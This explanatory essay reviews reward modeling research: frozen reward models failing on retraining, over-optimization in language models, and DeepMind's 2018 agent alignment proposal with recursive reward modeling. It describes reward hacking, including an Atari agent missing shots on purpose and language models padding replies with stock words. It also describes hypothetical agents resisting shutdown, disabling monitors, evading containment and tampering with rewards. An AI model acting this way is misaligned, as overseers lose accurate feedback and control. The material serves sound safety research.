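The reward model may be flawed even if online feedback produces a well-behaved agent, because the agent may never visit the situations the model gets wrong. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by extending the 2018 frozen-model test. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and then trained new agents on it from random initial weights.

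Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that earns reward for running forward. Each reward model received 2,000 synthetic comparisons over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each amount of training, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model, for a total of 50.

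Training the original agents for longer made them better but made the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues found a likely reason in the clips. When the original agent trained for 8 million steps, the clips mostly showed behavior with a high true reward, whereas with 1 million steps they covered the range from bad to good more evenly. The researchers hypothesized that a reward model trained mainly on good running may not learn to rate the clumsy movements a new agent starts with, and the new agent needs those ratings first.

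Old labels of poor play may remain useful after the agent has improved. The 2017 Atari system discarded them. The 2018 system kept them, but its frozen reward models still failed in three games, so keeping old labels is not enough to make a reward model reusable.

A second experiment tested whether averaging several reward models helps. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in one half. The original agents spent most of their time in that half, so the labels contained little information about the other half, and the reward model's output there was largely arbitrary.

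With a single reward model, some of the new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The reward model gave falsely high values to some squares outside the rewarded half, and these could attract a new agent. Averaging five reward models made the false rewards smaller, and every new agent did at least as well as its original.

Averaging barely affected the original agents, so a researcher evaluating only those agents would have seen no reason to use it. This may be relevant to the 2018 collapses, which all involved a single reward model, but the Atari experiments did not test whether averaging would have prevented them.

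These results come from simple tasks, and McKinney and colleagues were unsure whether the same cause explains the failures in Atari. They also found an exception on a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, where training the original agent for longer did not make the new agents worse, although by one measure the learned reward moved further from the true one.

How much a retraining failure matters depends on what the reward model is for. Someone who needs only one agent for one environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argued that a method whose reward model fails at retraining has at most learned a policy from preferences, not a reward function. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward model, for example with a better learning algorithm, needs it to work without the agent it was trained alongside.

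### Why low error on the training data is not enough

A frozen reward model can fail even if it is very accurate on its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically when low error guarantees a good policy. They measured a reward model's error as its average difference from the true reward on the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. They measured a policy's quality by its regret, which here is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

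In their definition, a training data distribution is safe if every reward model with error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The policy is the best one according to the reward model, so the definition assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly.

They first proved an encouraging result. If the data include every possible action in every possible situation, there is some ε small enough to make them safe. It is sufficient that

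ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) × (range J / range R) × min D × L

where γ is the discount factor, range J is the difference in total reward between the best and worst policies, range R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, and min D is the share of the data taken up by the rarest combination of situation and action.

The problem is min D, which is one in a million for a task with a million combinations of situation and action, all equally common in the data. For regret below 0.1, the formula then requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, even in the most favorable case, since (1 − γ) × range J is never larger than range R. Fluri and colleagues showed that their bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would not help much. An Atari game has far more than a million possible situations, and most of them never appear in the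 labeled clips.

With a more realistic ε, such as 0.01, a reward model can meet the error limit and still rate a bad policy as highly as any other. Suppose the bad policy visits only situations that make up less than 1 percent of the training data, and the reward model gives the highest possible reward in those situations but is correct everywhere else. Its error in those situations is at most the full range of the reward, so its average error is below 0.01. But the bad policy earns the highest possible reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher under this model.

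Collecting different data does not always solve the problem. If a task has more than 100 bad policies that visit completely separate situations, at least one of them must visit situations that make up less than 1 percent of the data, whatever data researchers collect. Fluri and colleagues thought this could easily happen with a chatbot, because it can give the same harmful answer in many unusual styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such an answer will hardly ever appear in the training data, so a reward model can rate it highly with almost no increase in its error.

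The proof shows that a bad reward model with low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Neural networks often do better than the worst case, and Fluri and colleagues left open how far their result explains failures in practice. The proof also assumes that the training data stay fixed while the agent optimizes the reward, as they do when the reward model is frozen. Online feedback keeps adding labels on whatever the agent is currently doing, so an exploit the agent uses often cannot remain rare in the data.

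Fixed data can cause problems even in unlimited amounts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers a reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model will always make some errors, and training puts them where the data are sparse. As the agent changes, it moves into regions where the errors are larger. In an example with a reward network of four hidden units, the true reward rose and then fell while the network stayed fixed. When the researchers twice refitted the same network to the agent's new behavior, the agent came close to the best policy.

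### Fixed and refreshed reward models for language models

Developers who train a language model on human preferences often use a fixed reward model. They collect labels on a starting model's answers, train a reward model on those labels, and then optimize the language model against it. They usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's. According to Fluri and colleagues, this penalty does not remove the worst-case problem if the starting model rarely gives the bad answers.

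Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the Atari finding. When the reward model stays fixed, its scores keep rising after the quality of the answers has begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimization. Updating the reward model with new feedback reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and often can't repair a policy that is already damaged. In the main experiments, the new feedback came from other models instead of people, so the results don't show how often people would miss an exploit.

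Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the closest equivalent of the Atari comparison in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter language model in four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and optimized the policy against it. A much larger reward model provided the preference labels and measured the results, as the true score does in Atari.

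With the first reward model, answer quality rose and then collapsed, becoming negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. With the fourth-round reward models, quality stayed positive even at that divergence. Reward models trained on all the labels so far did best. But one trained on only the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number, so the improvement was not just due to having more labels.

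Wolf and colleagues got the best results by returning to the original policy at the start of every round. This resembles the 2018 frozen-model test, since each reward model was used to train a policy other than the one that had produced its latest data. The method worked much better than the frozen models did in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. One possible reason is that a policy starting from a trained language model already writes sensible answers, while a new Atari agent plays badly in many different ways before it improves.

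Continuing from the latest policy was much less successful. After over-optimizing in the early rounds, the policy did not reach an average score above zero in the third or fourth round, even with new reward models. Wolf and colleagues attributed this partly to a loss of variety in its answers. The Pong agent in the example above has the same problem. Gains also flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after four.

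How researchers update the reward model also matters. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained two models to write for an expert reader, with a stronger language model in the role of the expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. Since the expert was too expensive to grade everything, a copy of the model in training graded most of the work. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, counting the result of training directly on the expert's scores as 100 percent:

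| How the grader changed | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8% | 39% |
| New instructions based on expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on expert feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning the grader worked far better than changing its instructions, which brought no gain for Haiku. To reach 100 percent, fine-tuning needed a third as many expert judgments as direct training for Qwen and a tenth as many for Haiku. But the comparison with the fixed grader overstates the benefit of refreshing the grader, because the fixed one had never trained on the expert's judgments. Some of the gain must come from initially learning what the expert wants.

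A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier to over-optimize than one trained on the full written assessments. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization difficult to reverse, so in their experiments with new instructions they checked for it regularly and stopped training when the expert's score fell.

Some researchers have tried to update reward models without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrained theirs on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers the current policy was more likely to produce. In a summarization test scored by a larger reward model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports that continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers sped up training and improved results on held-out questions.

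The summarization result is weaker evidence for refreshing than it appears, because Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, standard training won 59.6 percent of the time, changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further. The new weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 for stability. A pair of answers that had become a thousand times more likely would count less than 1 percent more.

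The most recent comparison uses reward models trained on human preferences and a much larger language model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on clinical counseling and creative writing. They left the reward model unchanged but corrected its scores during training. Every five steps, a separate language model searched a sample of answers for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and described any new ones. Another model then checked every answer for the habits on the list, and each match reduced the reward by 0.5.

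They measured quality with an external benchmark for each task:

| Task and method | Best result during training | Result after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, fixed reward | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, fixed reward | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the fixed reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark results fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and an annotator who saw one pair of answers at a time might have no reason to mark it down. The language model that wrote the penalties could detect the pattern because it compared 32 answers at once.

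The penalties reduced most of these habits but did not eliminate all of them, and quality still fell slightly after its peak. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the exploits their method had found. Training the policy with the retrained model alone still led to reward hacking, so correcting known exploits did not remove the need to keep monitoring the policy.

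## The 2018 proposal: reward modeling as a route to agent alignment

DeepMind's safety researchers already knew that agents had exploited the reward models in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye when they proposed to build on the method. Jan Leike, David Krueger, Tom Everitt, Miljan Martic, Vishal Maini and Shane Legg published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in November 2018, the same month as the Atari study with demonstrations. The paper reprinted a graph from that study in which the true score collapses.

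Leike's team was interested in tasks outside games, such as answering emails, writing software or running a business. These tasks have no score, and the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. The team asked how to build agents that do what their users intend, and called this the agent alignment problem.

In the formal version of the agent alignment problem, the agent takes actions and receives observations as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the environment supplies no reward. Instead, the user communicates with the agent. The definition doesn't specify the form of this communication, which could be demonstrations, scores or comparisons. A solution is a policy that does what the user intends, so two users with different intentions may need different policies in the same environment.

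The agent should still be free to surprise people. In the talk *Scalable agent alignment* (2019), Leike compared the boat that circled in the lagoon with move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. A person would not have done either of these things, so restricting an agent to humanlike behavior would rule out both. Only the goal of the task distinguishes the brilliant move from the useless circling.

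In reward modeling, the reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it by reinforcement learning. The user only has to judge results, while the agent works out which of its actions produced them. If the agent behaves badly, researchers can check whether the reward model or the policy is at fault, as Ibarz and colleagues did with their plots. Leike's team also expected to benefit from progress in reinforcement learning by switching to more capable agents, but the frozen-model results suggest that this won't work without further feedback.

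### Aims and assumptions

Leike's team wanted a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. A scalable solution keeps working for agents that outperform people across a wide range of tasks. An economical one has no drawbacks in cost or performance, because otherwise developers would have a reason to build unaligned agents instead. A pragmatic one is minimal but good enough in practice, much as physicists understand physics well enough to fly to the moon without having unified gravity with the other forces.

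The researchers were also pragmatic about how much evidence to require. They thought it sufficient to be confident that new systems are more aligned than current ones. This standard is lenient if the new systems are also more capable, because a higher-performing agent may be more likely to do something surprising that nobody intended. The researchers pointed out this risk themselves, but added that competence could also help, since a better agent is better at avoiding unsafe situations.

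The 2018 proposal sets out research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling is a scalable solution to agent alignment. The paper states that carrying out the proposal would not guarantee alignment.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Most people learn what others want, and machine learning systems have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the difference between cats and dogs in pictures. Leike's team acknowledged that these systems fail on inputs designed to fool them and on inputs unlike their training data, but did not think this contradicted the assumption. The comparison with cats and dogs is probably too favorable, because an agent in training moves toward whatever the reward model overrates, while photographs do not change in response to a classifier's mistakes.

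*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains that, even with more data, an algorithm can infer a reward only by assuming something about how the feedback relates to it. The experiments on regret cast doubt on the usual assumption that people compare total rewards. Leike's team saw part of this problem and wanted algorithms that learn how a particular person gives feedback. But such an algorithm needs some feedback it can already interpret, so they suggested starting with well-established kinds, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and building on those.

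The second assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. A person who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. If the assumption holds, users can train agents to do things the users can't do themselves, and agents can later help users evaluate harder tasks. "Easier" could mean less effort, fewer insights or, as in theoretical computer science, less computation.

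Leike's team acknowledged that the assumption can fail for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it. They argued that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. This helps only if the user can tell whether the explanation is sound or merely persuasive.

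Leike discussed further counterexamples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is much easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He still claimed that the assumption holds for academic research, including alignment research.

### A correct reward as a solution to many problems at once

Leike's team hoped that reward modeling would solve all design specification problems, in which an agent's incentives differ from the objectives that the user wants it to have. They gave five examples:

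- An agent may have an incentive to turn itself off, or to stop people from turning it off.
- It may have no incentive to avoid side effects unrelated to its objective, even irreversible ones.
- It may gain by cheating when nobody is supervising it, and by disabling the systems that monitor it.
- It may gain by getting around measures that people take to contain it.
- It may gain by creating other agents to help it, which may not be aligned either.

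They argued that people understand all of these intuitively and can therefore teach them. If users provide the right data and the reward model generalizes correctly, it will give low reward to an agent that blocks its off switch, so the agent will have no reason to do so. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike said the ambition was to solve the whole class of problems at once instead of individually.

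A short proof supports the claim that a suitable reward function exists. A history is the complete record of an agent's actions and observations so far. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids all the problems above. Suppose a reward function checks the history every few steps and rewards the agent if and only if the history is in H. As long as H is not empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will behave as intended.

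Suppose a cleaning robot works for 100 steps and gets 1 point after every tenth step if its history is still in H. A robot that cleans carefully throughout earns 10 points. One that breaks a vase at step 25 to save time earns only 2, because every later history includes the broken vase. A robot that blocks its off switch at step 25 also earns only 2, however well it cleans afterward. The best policy is therefore to clean carefully and leave the switch alone.

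The proof also requires that the agent can stay in H whatever the environment does, so H must not exclude histories merely because of bad luck. A more important limitation is that the proof takes H as given, when defining H is the hard part of the problem. Anyone who could specify exactly which histories belong to H could write the reward function by hand instead of learning it. The proof refutes the objection that no reward function could express these goals, but it gives no reason to think that people can teach one.

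Leike's team were open about what the proof leaves unproved:

- The reward model may lack the capacity to represent the function. The Atari reward models, for example, saw only the last four screens, so they could not have rewarded an agent according to its whole history.
- Learning the function may take more data than anyone can reasonably provide.
- The reward model may not generalize correctly to situations without feedback.
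- The trained agent may not behave closely enough to the optimal policy, which is the only kind of policy the proof covers.

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, which summarizes two papers for a January 2026 conference, reports proofs that aligning an agent to all human values is intractable and that reward hacking is inevitable for agents with bounded resources in large state spaces. The result about all human values does not directly affect the 2018 proposal, which concerns one user's intentions for the task at hand. The reward hacking result makes a complete solution to every specification problem look unrealistic, but it matters less for the pragmatic aim, since some reward hacking may be inevitable without being frequent or serious.

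### The five challenges

With unlimited feedback from the right situations, a reward model could store the correct reward for each one, but with a realistic amount, success depends on how well the model generalizes. Leike's team thought this problem might get easier as agents became more capable, because an agent that has already learned about cooperation or other people's beliefs may need much less feedback to learn what its user wants.

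Legg made a similar argument in *System Two Safety* (2023). He thought that specifying fairly normal human ethics would not be too hard for a future AI system, because it means pointing to something the system already understands. A discussion of the 2026 proofs raises the objection that the system must already have learned to distinguish the right concept from many others, so the information needed to do that must still be acquired, only during pretraining. The response was that 30 trillion words and word fragments of training text contain more information than the network can store, and that some information is much easier to get than other information. That seems right about the difficulty of getting the information, but it leaves open whether the user's feedback will pick out the right concept.

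**Feedback distribution.** A reward model must be accurate in situations the agent has never visited, so that the agent explores the good ones and avoids the bad ones. Leike's team knew of no principled solution to this form of distribution shift. They considered it worse for the reward model than for the policy, because more training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model still works.

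**Reward hacking.** Leike's team distinguished gaming a reward model from tampering with the reward. An agent games the model by finding behavior that the model wrongly rates highly. In the 2019 interview, Leike gave an example from Hero, where the player gets points for shooting spiders. One agent learned to stand close to a spider, start shooting and then turn around, so that the shot missed. The reward model gave a reward as if the shot were about to hit. The spider survived, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely. A more accurate reward model would remove this exploit.

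An agent tampers with the reward by interfering with the process that computes it. It might influence the user's feedback, alter the observations that reach the reward model, change the model's code or overwrite the reward in the computer's memory. Super Mario World, for instance, has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. Making the reward model more accurate doesn't stop an agent from bypassing it. The remedy is to secure the software, hardware and feedback.

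The boundary between reward gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object corrupted the evaluators' feedback through ordinary movements, without touching the software. Leike's team considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived. They took gaming more seriously and called it possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, because nobody knew whether improving the reward model would be enough in practice.

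Researchers can restart a simulation after any disaster, but some real-world outcomes are unacceptable even once. For example, a personal assistant must never send certain emails, and a cooking robot must never use poisonous ingredients. An agent has to learn about such outcomes without causing them, and avoid causing them by accident when its surroundings change or someone feeds it misleading inputs.

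An agent can behave badly even if its reward model is correct. Leike's team defined the "reward-result gap" as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be maximizing, judging by its behavior. The gap can arise if rewards are too rare, for example, or if the agent explores too little. It probably explains some of the low scores in the 2018 Atari study, but not all of them, because Leike's team judged the learned reward itself to be poorly aligned in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

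Krueger later worked on a more worrying version. *What is David Krueger working on?* describes how researchers trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right of a maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right. The reward had been correct throughout training, so checking the reward model would not have revealed that the agent had learned a different goal that earned the same reward.

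### Ten approaches

Leike's team matched ten possible approaches to the challenges:

| Approach | What it involves | Challenges it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Online feedback | Labeling the agent's latest behavior throughout training | Amount, distribution, reward hacking |
| Off-policy feedback | Judging behavior that has not occurred | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Existing data | Learning about human intentions from videos and text | Amount |
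| Hierarchical feedback | Judging fine details and the overall result separately | Amount |
| Natural language | Giving instructions and feedback in words | Amount, distribution |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Predicting the results of a plan and rating them before acting | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
| Side-constraints | Blocking some actions outright | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes |
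| Adversarial training | Searching for failures and training on them | Reward hacking, unacceptable outcomes, reward-result gap |
| Uncertainty estimates | Measuring how unsure the reward model is | Amount, distribution, reward-result gap |
| Inductive bias | Designing the network to generalize in suitable ways | Amount, distribution, reward-result gap |

Online feedback had the best experimental support in 2018, but it does not address unacceptable outcomes because the user can judge only what has already happened. With off-policy feedback, the user could warn the agent in advance. However, it is difficult to produce scenes for the user to judge, since generated videos of unfamiliar situations might omit important details or make no sense to people. Leike's team thought descriptions in words might be more practical.

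An agent that plans ahead could use such warnings to reject a harmful plan without trying it. Planning could also remove the incentive to tamper with the reward model. If the agent rates each possible future with its current reward model, it gains nothing by rewriting that model, because it still uses the current version to rate the outcome.

Penalizing an action is less reliable than blocking it, since an agent may accept a penalty to get a larger reward later. But blocking requires the user to know which actions lead to disaster, and on a complex task the user may need help from other agents to find out.

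Some of the approaches are expensive. Leike's team estimated that all the films on the Internet Movie Database longer than 40 minutes total about 500,000 hours. If annotating one hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, labeling them all would cost about $50 million. Adversarial training might also find more failures than users can label.

The work on inductive bias addresses the tendency of common neural networks to extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data. This means the predicted reward can grow without limit as inputs become more extreme, and an agent that maximizes reward has an incentive to find such inputs.

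### Evidence that an agent is aligned

Even if these approaches work, users need a reason to trust a particular agent. Leike's team discussed five sources of evidence: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees.

Keeping the reward model separate from the policy makes the system easier to check, because people can examine what the agent is trying to achieve without examining everything it does. Designers could also split the policy into a planner, which writes a plan for the user to read and approve, and an executor, which carries it out. Testers can try the reward model on comparisons it has not seen and put the agent in situations designed to make it misbehave. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a network in terms that people understand.

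Formal verification means proving that a network has a certain property. By 2018 researchers could do this for some networks with over a million parameters. But someone has to specify the property, and if the specification comes from a learned model, the proof is only as reliable as that model. Theoretical guarantees would show in advance how much data a learning algorithm needs, but Leike's team wrote of a "dire lack" of them for deep networks.

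They hoped such evidence would eventually lead to safety certificates, such as a score on a secret set of tests or a proof that a computer can check. Developers could use these to convince competitors and regulators that their systems are safe.

The 2018 proposal reprinted the Atari study's plots of learned reward against true score as an example of how to test a reward model, and counted Hero among the games with good alignment. But Hero was also one of the three games in which a new agent exploited the frozen reward model. Close agreement in such a plot is therefore weak evidence that a different agent won't exploit the reward model.

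### Why not another method?

Leike's team considered reward modeling the most promising direction, but they expected researchers to pursue others in parallel or combine them.

An agent that imitates a well-intentioned person closely enough should behave well too. However, imitation needs data from experts, whereas non-experts can often give feedback. Much of an expert's thinking, such as noticing an analogy with another problem, is hard to see in their actions. An imitator also has difficulty outperforming the person it copies. Leike's team still thought imitation could be useful for training research assistants that could help with other alignment work.

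Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior, but many rewards explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything is always a solution, because it makes every policy optimal. Behavior is also an inefficient way to communicate what you want. Asking for coffee every morning at 8 is much easier than making it yourself at 8 for several days while the agent watches.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats communication between the user and the agent as part of the problem. Both begin with the same probabilities for every possible reward function. The user then learns which one is true, and both act to maximize it. Leike's team objected that someone still has to choose the initial probabilities, which is another specification problem. They also thought the model assumes away the main difficulty, because if users could observe their own reward function, they could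 just give it to the agent.

A myopic agent maximizes only its immediate reward. It has less reason to resist shutdown or evade supervision, since the benefits of doing so usually come later. But the user then becomes responsible for working out which actions will have good long-term results and for avoiding long-term harm. This limits the agent to strategies that the user can recognize as good.

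Another option is to imitate an expert's reasoning by breaking a question into simpler ones. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, a system could ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long the fruit stays in storage. Leike's team saw this as a way to make agents easier to understand and trust, but they were unsure whether it could compete economically with reward modeling.

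In debate, two copies of an agent argue about a question, and a person decides which one made the most true and useful statements. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier than lying. Leike's team wanted evidence that this holds for statements that are hard to check, and that people can judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves. The concern about persuasion also applies to reward modeling, because a persuasive agent could mislead the person who labels its behavior.

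### Can the user's judgment be trusted?

Wei Dai raised an objection about the reliability of the user's judgment in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a LessWrong post that announced the proposal. Dai argued that we know human judgment to be safe only in a narrow range of circumstances, and that a very intelligent agent pursuing its reward could change the user's surroundings so much that the user's judgment would no longer be reliable. Dai noted that the proposal did not mention this problem, although one could consider it a form of reward hacking.

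Leike agreed that the problem was important and said people at DeepMind were thinking about it. He said that a person in the loop must be aligned, or at least recognize when their judgment is unreliable and ask for help. But he said the problem was outside the scope of the proposal, which was limited to one agent and one user because his team thought that case was the hardest technical part of alignment.

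Dai did not think the problem could be divided that way. The user might be an AI system with partly learned values, which gives sensible answers in familiar situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses elsewhere. Another agent that tries to help by maximizing those values could end up in a situation where the answers are random. A simple definition would count that agent as aligned with its user, but many people would find this unacceptable. Dai suggested presenting the proposal as work on an easier problem, one that assumes the user is safe, to avoid making alignment look easier than it is.

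This is a strong objection to the definition of the problem. If a user has no settled intentions about some situation, the reward model has nothing to learn accurately, and the first assumption fails. The objection matters less for a limited task such as ordering food, where the agent can stay within situations the user understands.

The proposal also excludes what Leike's team called the preference payload: whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different people's preferences and when the agent should disobey. They acknowledged that these questions are important but claimed that their method would work with any ethical or legal framework, given enough feedback. That may be true of the learning algorithm, but an agent that serves its user perfectly could still harm people who have no say in its feedback.

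Krueger has since put more weight on such matters, arguing in *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023) that safety is not purely a technical problem. In Krueger's view, keeping a person in the loop gets very expensive, and no single developer has enough incentive to pay for it because everyone benefits from a lower risk of human extinction. If so, the proposal's aim of an economical method will be hard to meet, since online feedback relies on this kind of human involvement.

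### What the researchers have said since

In the 2019 interview, Leike was still optimistic about reward modeling. He said it had worked on every problem his team had tried, including training agents to follow written instructions in 3D environments. But he said it was an open question whether training might produce an agent that pursues goals of its own, and that the method might be unsuitable for moral philosophy, where there are few hard facts to base feedback on. People can judge whether a book on ethics is novel and interesting, but it is much less clear how they would judge whether it improves their values.

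Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*) and later co-led its superalignment team. His goal had changed by 2022, when he argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that instead of solving alignment once and for all, researchers could build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques. The 2018 proposal had used "minimal viable product" to mean an alignment method that is good enough in practice. People would still have to evaluate the new system's work, so the second assumption remained essential. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluation is easier than generation for many important tasks, including alignment research.

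Legg came to prefer a different approach. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that correcting a language model's first reactions with feedback can be very helpful but is unlikely to be very robust, because it corrects the model's behavior only at scattered points. He wanted AI systems to reason explicitly about the consequences and ethics of each option, with people checking the reasoning. When Patel asked whether rewarding a system for seeming ethical might teach it to deceive, Legg agreed that reinforcement has "some dangerous aspects". His alternative resembles the 2018 idea of a planner whose plans people can read, and it has the same weakness, because people must be able to tell whether the reasoning is sound and whether it actually determines what the system does.

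Krueger was the most pessimistic. "I don't think alignment is a problem that can be solved," he said in *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* (2023). He expected methods to keep improving but not to reach the very high standard needed to rule out an existential catastrophe, so he wanted people to be able to agree not to build or deploy certain systems. The disagreement is partly about standards, because a method could make each new system more aligned than the last, as the 2018 proposal asked, and still not meet the standard Krueger set.

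Leike, by then at Anthropic, was more optimistic than ever in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that simple measures were very effective at making language models better aligned. Anthropic had used some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for reward modeling to reduce one type of harmful behavior by AI agents to almost zero in its tests. This somewhat supports the 2018 hope that capable agents would need less feedback. But the tests used one AI system to provoke misbehavior and another to judge it, which Leike called the best available measure but "very imperfect".

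Leike also stressed that researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, he expected many current methods to stop working as they had, and he called this problem unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks that lacked a clear measure of success and had made little progress. His answer was to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do. Experts could still check its work because it would be in their own field.

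A commenter on the post doubted that checking would be enough. Science corrects its mistakes partly because independent groups make different ones, but copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same subtle errors of judgment. DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to use AI systems to help align more capable ones, but *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether companies will spend their resources on this when the time comes.

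## Recursive reward modeling: agents that help people evaluate other agents

Reward modeling only works if the user can tell a good result from a bad one. Users may be unable to judge a program in machine code because it is too technical, a company's computer network because it is too complex, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem because its effects take too long to appear. For such tasks, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people use agents they have already trained to help them judge the next agent's work.

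### The procedure

Leike's team described a sequence of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on:

1. The user trains A₁ by ordinary reward modeling, on a task whose results the user can judge unaided.
2. The user trains A₂ on a harder task. A₁ helps the user judge A₂'s results, for example by summarizing them, finding relevant information or solving a small problem that the user has set aside. A reward model learns from these assisted judgments, and A₂ trains on its output.
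3. A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and the process repeats.

A₁'s task is to help the user judge A₂'s work, not to practice an easier version of it, so the user has to know what A₂ will do before training A₁. In the 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Leike therefore planned backward from the final task. Suppose an agent designs computer chips that are too complicated for even an expert to understand. The user can still list what matters in a chip, such as its speed and how hot it gets, and assign a helper to report on each. If a report on heat is also too hard to judge, the user lists what matters in such a report and adds another layer of helpers. Once a person can directly judge every remaining task, training starts with those tasks and works back up.

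Consulting all the helpers about everything the main agent does would be far too slow. Leike's solution was to train one reward model to predict how the people and helpers would together judge the agent's behavior. The main agent learns from that model, much as the Atari agents learned from a model trained on human judgments of under 1 percent of their play.

Leike's team also gave the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. To judge one novel, the user would have to read the whole book, and the agent might need thousands of judgments. Helper agents could summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, and each involves writing much less text than a novel. The user trains the helpers by reward modeling, then reads their reports on each new novel before judging it.

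A person can't tell whether a plot summary is accurate without knowing the plot, so training the summarizer still seems to require someone to read the novels. The user could train it on short stories and hope it generalizes to novels, or add helpers that summarize single chapters. OpenAI later tried something close to the second option.

### Simpler tasks and a complete list

Each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. Otherwise, training the helper would be as hard as the original problem. Here the proposal relies on its assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

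The list of things to check must also be complete. Leike's team warned that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the result, the new agent may optimize that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if none of the novelist's helpers checks for originality, the agent could earn a high reward by retelling a published book with the names changed. Training the existing helpers further would not fix this, because their reports on the plot, grammar and characters would already be accurate.

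Leike expected human experts to write these lists at first, and thought that might be enough for three to five layers of helpers. Beyond that, people may not know how to divide up the evaluation. One agent could then propose a list while another looks for omissions, or the user could judge the list by real-world outcomes. Leike called this "very, very far future stuff". The scheme also becomes hardest to check at this stage, because the person no longer decides independently what counts as a good result.

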